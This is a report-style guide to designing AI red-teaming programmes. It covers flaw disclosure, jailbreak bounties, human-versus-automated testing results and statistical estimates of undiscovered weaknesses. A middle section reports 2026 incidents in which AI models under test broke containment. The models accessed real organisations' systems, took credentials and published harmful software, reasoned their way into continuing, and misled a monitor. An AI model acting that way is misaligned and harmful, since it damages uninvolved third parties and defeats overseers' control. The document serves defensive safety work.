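Stanford HAI describes a remedy that Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues proposed in 2025. Companies would offer good-faith testers a legal safe harbour, which protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts. In return, testers would avoid harming users, respect privacy and report responsibly. They would describe each flaw on a standard form, based on those used in software security, so that developers could reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it was. A Disclosure Coordination Center would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers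 had done about them. It would also help developers communicate with each other, because a flaw in one system often appears in others with similar training data or designs.

Longpre says people who find flaws currently either email the developer and hear nothing back, or publicise the flaws on social media. Neither route ensures that the flaw gets fixed. In April 2025 the researchers were building a prototype website for reporting flaws and looking for partners to try out the centre.

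A developer offering a safe harbour can give up only its own right to sue, so its promise would not protect a contributor from legal action by others if a test letter ended up on a real newspaper's website. Somebody also has to judge whether a tester acted in good faith, and a company embarrassed by a finding is not neutral. Written permission for a named project leaves less room for dispute. For the library programme, it should cover the model versions, people, dates, permitted activities and what the groups may publish.

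Developers may not reply to a request for permission to test their models. For their 2026 study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues had authorised access to one company's proprietary models and asked several other companies for the same permission. None replied, and the researchers left those models out. Treating silence as a refusal was responsible, but it limits what readers can learn. If companies often fail to reply, published comparisons will mostly cover models that anyone can download, and a company can keep its models out by not responding. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking early, setting a date for switching to another model, and naming in the report the companies that didn't reply.

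### Handling dangerous information

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. A precise question about a weapon can be hazardous, because it may reveal which step is difficult. Someone other than its author should therefore read each task before the programme issues it, and decide whether to publish it, replace it with a harmless stand-in, give it only to a dedicated team, or drop it.

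Testing on a harmless stand-in subject does not always make the method safe. A letter about library hours is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a prompt that reliably hides the fact that 500 letters came from one source might work equally well in a political campaign. The concealment cells in the programme's grid therefore need tighter rules than the writing cells, even though both concern the library.

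Splitting a sensitive task among several groups can keep any one of them from learning the whole method. The existing grid does not do this, because the organiser designed it to cover every cell. Group A owns or checks cells in four of the five stages, all except delivery. For a more dangerous subject, the organiser could give each group cells from one stage only, but the groups would then find it harder to notice problems that arise between stages. Groups I to L have to run whole campaigns, so they would need stricter selection and security instead.

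The organiser must then decide who can read the results. Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts may contain hazardous details. They suggest removing any that the conclusions don't depend on, and sending the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security. Feffer and colleagues, whose experiments produced usable harmful content, publish only shortened examples but offer the raw attacks on request to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. In the library programme, a second reader needs the full transcripts of a concealment test, while the other groups need only the scores.

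Publication can also happen in stages. Feffer and colleagues promise to notify the developers of their five open-weight target models before releasing any raw data. The library programme might tell the developer on day 1, a trusted outside reviewer on day 14 and the public on day 90. A developer that wants more time should have to give a reason, because otherwise it could block publication by not replying. Waiting helps less when people can download the model, because the developer can't fix the copies they already have.

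### Secrecy and outside checking

Two projects from 2026 differed greatly in secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme that also covered GPT-5.6. The other project, a competition published in March 2026, was open to the public.

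| | OpenAI's biology bounties | Competition published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Trusted testers and applicants whom OpenAI had reviewed | Members of the public |
| Reward | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, raised to $50,000 in July | $40,000 in total |
| Who receives the data | OpenAI | UK and US government institutes receive everything; each partner laboratory receives the data on its own models and on open-weight ones |
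| What participants must keep secret | In the April terms, all prompts, answers, findings and communications | The organisers withhold most of the successful attacks |
| What the public can use | The rules of the bounty | The test software and 95 attacks |

Keeping a working biology prompt secret is easy to defend, because anyone who obtained it could use it until OpenAI repaired the safeguard. But the agreement also covers findings and communications, and OpenAI did not give the number of testers or successes in either of its two announcements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because nobody had won or because it wanted to attract more skilled people. Publishing the number of testers, attempts and repairs would not help anyone make a weapon, so a narrower agreement could protect the prompts and answers while allowing participants to discuss the rest.

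The two government institutes have all the data from the March competition, so they can examine results that the companies might prefer to play down. Dziemian and colleagues also offer to run their full set of attacks on request, so others can test a new model without seeing the attacks.

The public sample, however, doesn't represent the results well. The 95 attacks are about 1 per cent of the successes. All worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and none worked on any closed model. Releasing only these attacks protects the closed models, several of whose developers helped organise the contest, but leaves some risk with people who run Qwen. The public also can't use the sample to recalculate the published success rates.

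A public body could also test the system confidentially. Anthropic says the US and UK institutes' tests of its safeguards have materially improved the security of its systems. That is the developer's own assessment, and the public has to trust both the company and the institutes. The library programme could give one outside reviewer all its transcripts and the right to publish an opinion without the programme's approval. Everyone else would receive the instructions, the counts and the harmless letters.

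### When tests reached real systems

Containment means keeping a system under test from acting on anything outside the test. Several developers disclosed failures of containment in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI reported that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that in six of them Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

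Anthropic and the security-testing firm Irregular shared responsibility for these six runs. Irregular had built the environments and given one fictional target the same name as a real website. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but did not limit where they could look. The environments were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters to measure what the models could do, and it later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

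According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also operated the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed and a separate one that OpenAI reported on 4 August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, adds that a model Meta was still developing had hacked a third party's system, which Meta attributed to the testing company's misconfiguration. An Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's incident had arisen from the same problem as Anthropic's and that the firm was strengthening the security of its tests. Developers hire outside firms partly for their independence, but a mistake by one firm can affect every developer that hires it.

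UK AISI disclosed a different kind of failure on 4 August. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Checking that the environment was sealed could not have prevented this. A test that needs internet access also needs clear limits on what the model may do and a monitor that can stop the model when it exceeds them.

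Anthropic stopped its tests quickly but took months to find the incidents. It began its review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently, Anthropic found transcripts of a fourth incident, from January, that its review had missed.

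Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. METR's investigation will initially run for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs had finished. A small sample is likely to miss rare events. A random 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six harmful ones. Reviewers would have needed to read about 39 per cent of the runs to have a 95 per cent chance. The harmful runs each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor watching every run would probably have had time to intervene.

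An organiser can't rely on the model to stop itself. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational than model failures, largely because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it had given their written reasoning too much weight. One model had stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that test. Clues that an attack was unauthorised made another model, Claude Opus 4.7, much less likely to proceed, so written limits are useful but not sufficient.

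A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors to wrongly treat the model's actions as simulated, although the company's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor should therefore check network activity and actions as well as the model's explanations.

### What the companies paused and changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). These pauses reduced the immediate danger, but when tests are paused, developers and governments have to wait longer to learn about new models.

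When outside tests resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. The tester also examines the environment for weaknesses under close supervision, and confirms that each task can be solved, because a model that can't solve a task may look for a solution elsewhere. The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. It should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its limits, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

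The library programme needs similar rules even though it doesn't test cyberattacks. A model that believes its town is fictional might email a real councillor. The organiser should check that the invented town, newspaper and residents have no real namesakes, and that the closed test site can't send messages to anyone outside it. The model also needs an approved way to abandon its task. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, the model broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

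### Who does what, and who can stop a test

The following division of duties adapts Anthropic's rules to a programme with many contributors and adds duties that the incidents suggest.

| Party | Before the tests | During the tests | After an incident | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | States which safeguards are off and what testers may do | Monitors use of the model on its own servers | Searches its records for similar cases | All access to its model |
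| Organiser | Writes the limits, approves the contractor's checks and decides who sees what | Keeps a named person on call | Tells affected outsiders, the developer and all groups | The whole programme |
| Contractor that runs the test environment | Seals and checks the environment, and confirms that tasks have solutions | Monitors every run | Keeps the logs and tells every client with a similar environment | Any run, or the whole environment |
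| Contributor | Reads the limits and completes a supervised trial | Supervises any agent it starts | Reports at once and changes nothing | Its own run; it can also ask for a general stop |

Anyone who sees a model exceed its limits should be able to stop that run without asking permission. A late stop may harm someone who never agreed to take part, which is worse than the few hours usually lost to an unnecessary one. The prize rules must not punish contributors for stopping, so those who stop a run and report it promptly should get the lost time back.

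Restarting a test should be harder than stopping it. The organiser should approve a restart only after the contractor has found the cause of the stop and repeated the checks, and the developer has agreed in writing. A developer could also abuse its power to withdraw access by ending a test that is producing embarrassing results. The programme can't prevent this, but it can ask for written reasons and publish the date and stated cause of every stop.

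The contractor should notify its other clients on the day it learns of a fault. Anthropic told Irregular four days after halting its own tests, and a contractor can't warn others about a fault it doesn't know about. A contract that bars the contractor from discussing one client's tests with another could also delay warnings, so the organiser should get an exception for safety warnings before signing.

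The organiser can test these arrangements in week 1 by placing a dummy mailbox just outside the permitted limits and sending it a message from the test site. If the message arrives, the environment is not sealed, and if nobody stops the run, the monitoring doesn't work either. The organiser should also time how long the person on call takes to respond, including at 3 a.m., because some runs will continue through the night.

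## Comparing the three options and combining them

A few studies, nearly all of them on computer security or the safeguards of language models, have compared people and AI systems on the same targets. The results can help an organiser divide the work, but they depend heavily on who took part, how long they had and what counted as success.

### Manual and automated attempts on one platform

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Most challenges involved making a guarded language model reveal a secret or do something its instructions forbade. Some people typed every attempt, while others wrote programs to make attempts for them. Among those who used any automation on a challenge, 69.5 per cent solved it, compared with 47.6 per cent of those who worked only by hand. Dreadnode owns the platform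 that hosted the challenges and sells the automated testing agent described earlier, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The difference varied a great deal between challenges, as these six show.

| Challenge | People who tried it | Share who automated | Solved by hand | Solved with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model write an exact text | 242 | 11% | 60% | 77% |
| Reveal a hidden phrase | 200 | 7% | 47% | 71% |
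| Reveal protected knowledge | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| Misuse an agent's tools | 311 | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Reach hidden records, first database | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| Reach hidden records, second database | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |

Opposite methods seem to have worked better on the two database challenges, but only about four people automated the first and about four worked by hand on the second. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation is best for systematic searching and that manual work is sometimes better when a task needs a creative idea. Most of the individual challenges have too few results to confirm this.

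The choice of challenge doesn't explain the overall gap. If manual users had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, the published rates imply that about 48 per cent would still have succeeded. Persistence probably explains much more. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The first sorting rule also labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so most visitors who gave up after three tries were counted as manual failures. Participants chose whether to write a program, and those who did may have been more skilled or determined.

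The gap almost disappears when we count the challenges that at least one user in each group solved. Manual users solved 28 of the 30 and users of automation solved 29, although there were about 18 times as many manual entries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that people collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of safeguard tests, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. A group succeeds when any member does, so its result, like the best of many attempts, isn't comparable with an average over individuals.

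The study doesn't establish which method is faster. Mulla and colleagues give median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. They describe this as a 5.2-fold difference, but the figures give 7.7. They also report a manual solving time for the second database challenge, although their table shows that nobody solved it by hand. As they point out, people rarely write a program for something they can finish by hand in five minutes, so the automated times come mostly from harder cases.

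### Professionals and agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for security flaws in the same university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate component checks each report before submission. The researchers ran a cheaper version based on GPT-5 and a more expensive one based on a mixture of models.

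| | Ten professionals together | ARTEMIS, cheaper version | ARTEMIS, expensive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 71 | 11 | 11 |
| Valid reports | 69 (97%) | 6 (55%) | 9 (82%) |
| Fees or model costs | $20,000 | $18.21 an hour | $59 an hour |

The expensive version came second, ahead of nine of the professionals. That rank depends on a score that adds the technical difficulty of each flaw to its severity. It would have come third by the number of valid findings or by difficulty alone. The other agents did much worse, and two more refused the task. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's own Codex and 19.4 in a third system, so a comparison between people and AI depends a good deal on the software around the model.

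The hourly rates make the agents look much cheaper than they were, because they cover only the use of the models. A member of the research team watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Ten hours of model use cost about $30 per valid finding for the cheaper version and $66 for the expensive one. Suppose a supervisor costs $60 an hour, close to average US pay for a professional tester, and each report takes an hour to check at the same rate. The cost per valid finding is then

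cheaper version: (182 + 600 + 660) / 6 ≈ $240

expensive version: (590 + 600 + 660) / 9 ≈ $206.

The version with a third of the running cost now costs more per confirmed finding. Each professional received a flat $2,000, so on the same assumption about checking, the professionals cost about $352 per valid report. The agents are still cheaper, but by less than half instead of a factor of four to ten. One supervisor could also watch several agents, which would widen the gap again.

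The time limits were only roughly equal. Lin and colleagues counted the first ten of the agents' 16 hours, to match the ten hours they asked of the professionals. But ARTEMIS ran almost three sub-agents at once on average, and the top-scoring professional had researched the network extensively before the timed period began. Each version of ARTEMIS ran once, so nobody knows how much its score would vary between runs. The researchers say the samples were too small for proper statistical tests.

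The most useful result for an organiser may be how little the testers' findings overlapped. The professionals' 69 valid reports covered 49 distinct flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it couldn't handle the graphical interface. ARTEMIS found a flaw on an older server that no professional did, because their browsers refused to load its page. At least for these flaws, adding ARTEMIS to the professionals, or a professional to ARTEMIS, would have found more than adding another tester of the same kind.

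### Newer results and tasks that machines can mark

These agents used models from mid-2025, and later results are more favourable to machines. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did. In an earlier study, also by RAND, AI help gave people no statistically significant benefit, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. The newer study used newer models and also let agents do the work instead of advising a person, so the difference in results can't be attributed to either change alone.

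The false reports may also be temporary, at least for some kinds of flaw. In May 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that 271 vulnerabilities found with Anthropic's Mythos had "almost no false positives", according to a news report cited in *MobileCybench* (2026). Mozilla identified 423 security fixes in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

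One reason for such results is that some flaws are easy to confirm. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI systems are best at finding errors in how a program handles memory, because these errors crash the program or set off an automatic checker. A model can therefore propose a flaw and test it with almost no effort, thousands of times if necessary. There is no such automatic signal when a letter about library hours changes a reader's mind. In the library programme, machines should have the greatest advantage in checking whether a plan stays within an actor's budget, and the least in judging whether a campaign would work. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) observes that even evaluators of safeguard tests apply inconsistent standards of harm.

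Agents also do better when somebody has chosen the target. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three models from 2025 solved nine of ten laboratory challenges based on real flaws, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports that the agents' effectiveness fell sharply when they had to choose their own targets and priorities. An organiser can therefore expect more from an agent given a single cell of the grid than from one asked for the whole analysis, though 2026 models may have narrowed the difference.

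### Why nobody has compared whole analyses

None of these studies compares complete capability-risk analyses. They count network flaws or broken safeguards, which someone can confirm within hours, but a complete analysis also requires judging uplift and severity. In Schwartz and colleagues' terms, the studies test a system's immediate outputs, not the effects of people using it.

A direct comparison would also be expensive. Running the library programme five times with each of the three options would cost $3 million, at $200,000 a run, and all 15 analyses would have to be done on the same model before its developer replaced it. The judges would also need to know the right answer, which nobody does for a harm that hasn't happened. The closest substitute so far is the trial in which researchers graded AI agents' work on their own unpublished questions, but it had no human team working to the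 same deadline.

A developer could run a smaller comparison by training a few harmless abilities into a test model, telling nobody what they are, and asking a team, a pipeline and a crowd with equal budgets to find them and rate their severity. This would compare how well each option finds abilities and, in part, how well it judges them, but not how well it estimates real-world harm.

### What each option does well

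The table below combines the direct comparisons with the evidence on each option from earlier sections. "Measured" marks a figure observed in a real exercise, and "judgement" marks an entry based on experts' opinions or on reasoning.

| | Dedicated team | AI pipeline | Open contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Members may share blind spots (judgement); ten professionals working separately found 49 distinct flaws (measured) | One run produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 clusters (measured) | People from many occupations can take part (judgement), but 50 of 464 made 88% of the attempts (measured) |
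| Depth | Best for long tasks and experiments with people (judgement) | Did all the engineering in two research projects but showed poor research judgement (measured, small sample) | About nine messages per conversation at DEF CON (measured); bounties allow longer work (judgement) |
| Cost per confirmed finding | $290 in fees per valid network flaw (measured) | $30 to $66 in model use (measured); over $200 with supervision and checking (judgement) | $2.80 to $4.60 in prizes per broken safeguard, with duplicates and without staff costs (measured) |
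| Speed | Several weeks for full expert testing at UK AISI (judgement, from its plan) | 7,727 trials in about three hours (measured); checking takes longer (judgement) | Contests last from days to about a month (measured), plus time to prepare and recruit (judgement) |
| Secrecy | Easiest to control (judgement) | Few people see the results, but the agents themselves need containing (judgement) | Hardest to control (judgement) |
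| Repeatability | Depends on the log and on staff who stay (judgement) | Can rerun the same tasks on each new model (judgement) | At least half the successful attacks worked again on several models (measured); the same crowd may not return (judgement) |

The costs can't be compared across the columns because a professional who finds a serious flaw in a network has done much more than a contestant whose prompt works on a chatbot.

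The secrecy row has the least evidence, but secrecy may determine which option to choose. If a finding could help someone build a weapon, an organiser can't invite the public to look for it, however cheap each finding would be. Breadth matters more than secrecy for the library study, because little in it needs to stay secret apart from the concealment tests.

### Three orders of work

**A specialist can write the first tasks by hand and a pipeline can then vary them**, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. This suits harms that people already understand. Lin and colleagues tested how much direction helps by giving ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one with only the name of the machine. It found every flaw at least once across the levels of hint, so its main weakness was recognising what to look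 for. The effect was larger in an older experiment cited in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), where an agent succeeded against 87 per cent of known flaws when it had their descriptions and 7 per cent when it didn't. Direction also reduces false reports. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), which draws on work with AI agents on several kinds of software, recommends narrowing the scope of each analysis and testing each suspected flaw in the running program.

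The danger is that the pipeline multiplies the expert's blind spots along with the expert's ideas.

In the **crowd-then-machines** combination, residents supply the ideas and a pipeline tests how widely each one works. For example, if someone mentions that the buses don't run on Sundays, the pipeline tries the point in letters to pensioners, students and people without cars. This suits a subject where local or personal knowledge matters and each idea is safe to share. Reviewers should confirm an idea before the pipeline expands it, because 50 letters for each of 60 ideas would make 3,000 letters, and two campaigners spending ten minutes each on every letter would need 1,000 hours in total. Reading five letters per idea would take them 100 hours.

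One way to combine the options is to run the AI pipeline first and have specialists examine whatever looks worrying. Similarly, a result in UK AISI's automated tests can trigger manual work. This order suits a team that has to screen many models, or many actors, and can't study them all in depth. Specialists spend their time on the most promising cases, but they may stop looking for anything the pipeline didn't flag. To guard against this, each specialist can spend an hour writing down possible harms before seeing the pipeline's list.

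Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise a strategy and machines explore it, but their figures don't show that mixing the two works best. People who used only automation solved 76.9 per cent of their challenges, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who mixed automated and manual sessions. Some of the mixed users had probably changed method because they were stuck, so the figures don't show that mixing does harm either. Zhang and colleagues also favour a hybrid, but both recommendations are based on judgement.

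An organiser can use different orders for different parts of the programme. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes a system that assigns each audit activity to automation, people with AI help, or people alone. In the library programme, software could remove exact duplicates, a campaigner could use a model to think of more kinds of resident, and only people would rate severity.

The dedicated groups and the crowd could search separately until the end of week 4. The pipeline would expand the confirmed findings in weeks 5 and 6, and the campaigners would examine the results in week 7. Searching separately at first would duplicate some work but keep the overlap between their lists of findings informative.

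### A budget for the library programme

Suppose the 12 groups' own institutions pay their regular staff, and the programme's $200,000 pays for everything else. The prices below are invented, including the rate of $80 an hour for outside specialists.

| Part | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | $80,000 | One trial with 3,720 residents at $10 each, and 535 hours of specialists' time |
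| AI pipeline | $40,000 | $10,000 of model use and computing, and 375 hours of engineering and monitoring |
| Community | $30,000 | $10,000 for contributors, and $20,000 for coordination, accounts, identity checks and local recruitment |
| Checking | $40,000 | 500 hours of review |
| Reserve | $10,000 | Empty cells, repeat tests and higher fees for neglected tasks |

The trial with residents costs almost half the team's budget, so the programme can afford only one of that size. The effect cells for the other three actors will need a cheaper measure, such as asking residents to rate their support on a scale. Most of the pipeline's budget pays for people, because monitoring the models costs more than running them.

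Checking gets a fifth of the budget, and reading submissions takes up more than half of that. Two campaigners need a total of 225 hours to read the 675 submissions that the automated judge flags, and one needs another 67 hours to read a sample of 400 that it dismissed. That leaves 208 hours for the pipeline's output, severity ratings and appeals.

Suppose the organiser moves $30,000 from checking to the pipeline and the community, hoping for more findings. The remaining $10,000 buys 125 hours of checking, enough for two campaigners to each read the same 375 flagged submissions. If two-thirds of those are valid, as before, the programme confirms 250 submissions instead of 450. If the extra money raises the number of flagged submissions by half, to about 1,010, the campaigners never reach 635 of them. Using one reader for each submission would double the number they read, but the programme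 would no longer know how often its reviewers disagree. If the programme published the unread submissions anyway, about one in three would be invalid.

Security programmes have run into this problem on a larger scale. *MobileCybench* cites figures from two companies that run bug bounties. At Bugcrowd, the triage queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks, and at HackerOne the number of reports more than doubled between February and May 2026. HackerOne also paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty in March. Better tools won't necessarily help. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that even a tool that identifies a real flaw in one of every five reports can overwhelm human reviewers if it runs continuously.

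### Estimating what everyone has missed

By the end of week 4, suppose the dedicated groups have found 40 distinct weaknesses and the crowd has found 60, after reviewers have removed false reports and duplicates. Both lists contain 24 of them, so the organiser can estimate the total as group A could from two models' lists of arguments. The groups found 24 of the crowd's 60, or 40 per cent. If they found 40 per cent of all the weaknesses, and their list has 40 entries, the total is

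40 × 60 / 24 = 100.

Together the two lists contain 40 + 60 − 24 = 76 different weaknesses, which leaves an estimated 24 that nobody has seen, by coincidence the same as the number on both lists. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how a software security team can do this by leaving the flaws it finds unrepaired and seeing how many of them a second team finds. This works only if the software doesn't change much between the two searches, so the library programme has to keep the same model version for both.

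With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 81 to 118 weaknesses in total, or 5 to 42 still unseen. The estimate also depends on careful checking. If the crowd's list had included 30 false findings, none of them matched by the groups, the estimated total would have been 40 × 90 / 24 = 150. Unmerged duplicates can inflate it in a similar way.

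The organiser can use the estimate to set a stopping rule before anyone is attached to the results. The crowd found 24 of the groups' 40 weaknesses, or 60 per cent, so a second crowd of equal skill might find about 14 of the estimated 24 still unseen. Another open call would cost $30,000, plus about $23,000 for review, or roughly $3,700 for each new weakness. About ten would then remain, and a third call might find six of them at over $9,000 each. If the programme decides in week 1 to pay no more than $5,000 for a new finding, it should run the second call and skip the third. With only $10,000 in reserve, it can't afford even the second, so it should report that the search stopped for lack of money, with perhaps 24 weaknesses still unseen.

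A count gives a mildly annoying letter the same weight as a concealed mass campaign, so the organiser should repeat the estimate for severe findings alone. If the groups found six severe cases, the crowd found five, and two appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15, of which nine are known. Two shared findings are too few for a reliable figure, but the result is a good reason to spend the reserve on severe cases.

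Another rule, for open calls, needs only one list. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the chance that the next encounter with a defect will reveal a new one, and recommends testing until an upper bound on that chance falls below an acceptable risk. The basic estimate divides the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of encounters. If the crowd's 450 valid submissions include 18 weaknesses reported only once, the estimate is 18/450, or 4 per cent, so the organiser would expect one new weakness in every 25 further valid submissions. This estimate describes what more of the same crowd would find, and a weakness that almost nobody runs into barely affects it, even if the harm would be severe.

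### Shared instructions and planted weaknesses

The overlap estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every weakness is equally easy to find, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out. Shared instructions break both assumptions. Suppose the model has 150 weaknesses, but the instructions given to both the groups and the crowd point towards only 100 of them. If the groups find 40 of those 100, the crowd finds 60 and 24 are on both lists, the estimate is 100. The other 50 don't appear in the calculation because nobody looked for them. Feffer and colleagues make the general point that which risks get covered depends on how the exercise is designed.

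Differences in difficulty have a similar effect even when the teams have separate instructions. Suppose there are 100 weaknesses, half easy and half hard, and two teams each find 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Each team finds 50, and on average they share 32 easy and two hard ones. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together the teams have found 66, so they would expect to have missed about eight weaknesses, but they have missed 34.

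Dividing the search area between the groups and the crowd biases the estimate in the other direction. If the groups take the writing cells and the crowd takes the delivery cells, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be far too high. To produce a useful estimate, both have to search the same area from different starting points. The organiser could give the groups the five-stage threat model and ask the crowd only how someone might secretly win the town over.

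More lists would also help. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for bugs of unequal difficulty, testers of unequal skill, or both. These versions need several searches rather than two, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) states that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. The programme could create several lists at no extra cost by dividing the crowd's private first-week contributions by contributor.

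Planting known weaknesses provides a check that doesn't depend on overlap. It works like planting false citations to test a verifier, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes the same practice in software. The developer of the library programme's model could train 20 harmless weaknesses into the test copy, such as signing letters with invented names whenever a prompt mentions the library's café. If the testers find 12 of the 20, and they have found the same share of the real weaknesses, then the 76 real ones they found are 60 per cent of a total of about 127, and 51 remain unseen.

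That is well above the first estimate of 100. The difference could mean that the groups and the crowd miss the same kinds of weakness, or it could be chance. With 12 of the 20 planted weaknesses found, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent, which puts the total between 94 and 211. The planted weaknesses may also be harder or easier to find than the real ones. Somebody outside the programme should choose which weaknesses to plant, because an organiser who wrote the instructions will tend to choose kinds that the instructions already cover.

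Contributors should receive the same reward for finding a planted weakness as for finding a real one, since they can't tell the difference. The organiser has to remove the planted weaknesses from the published results and confirm with the developer that none remain in the released version.
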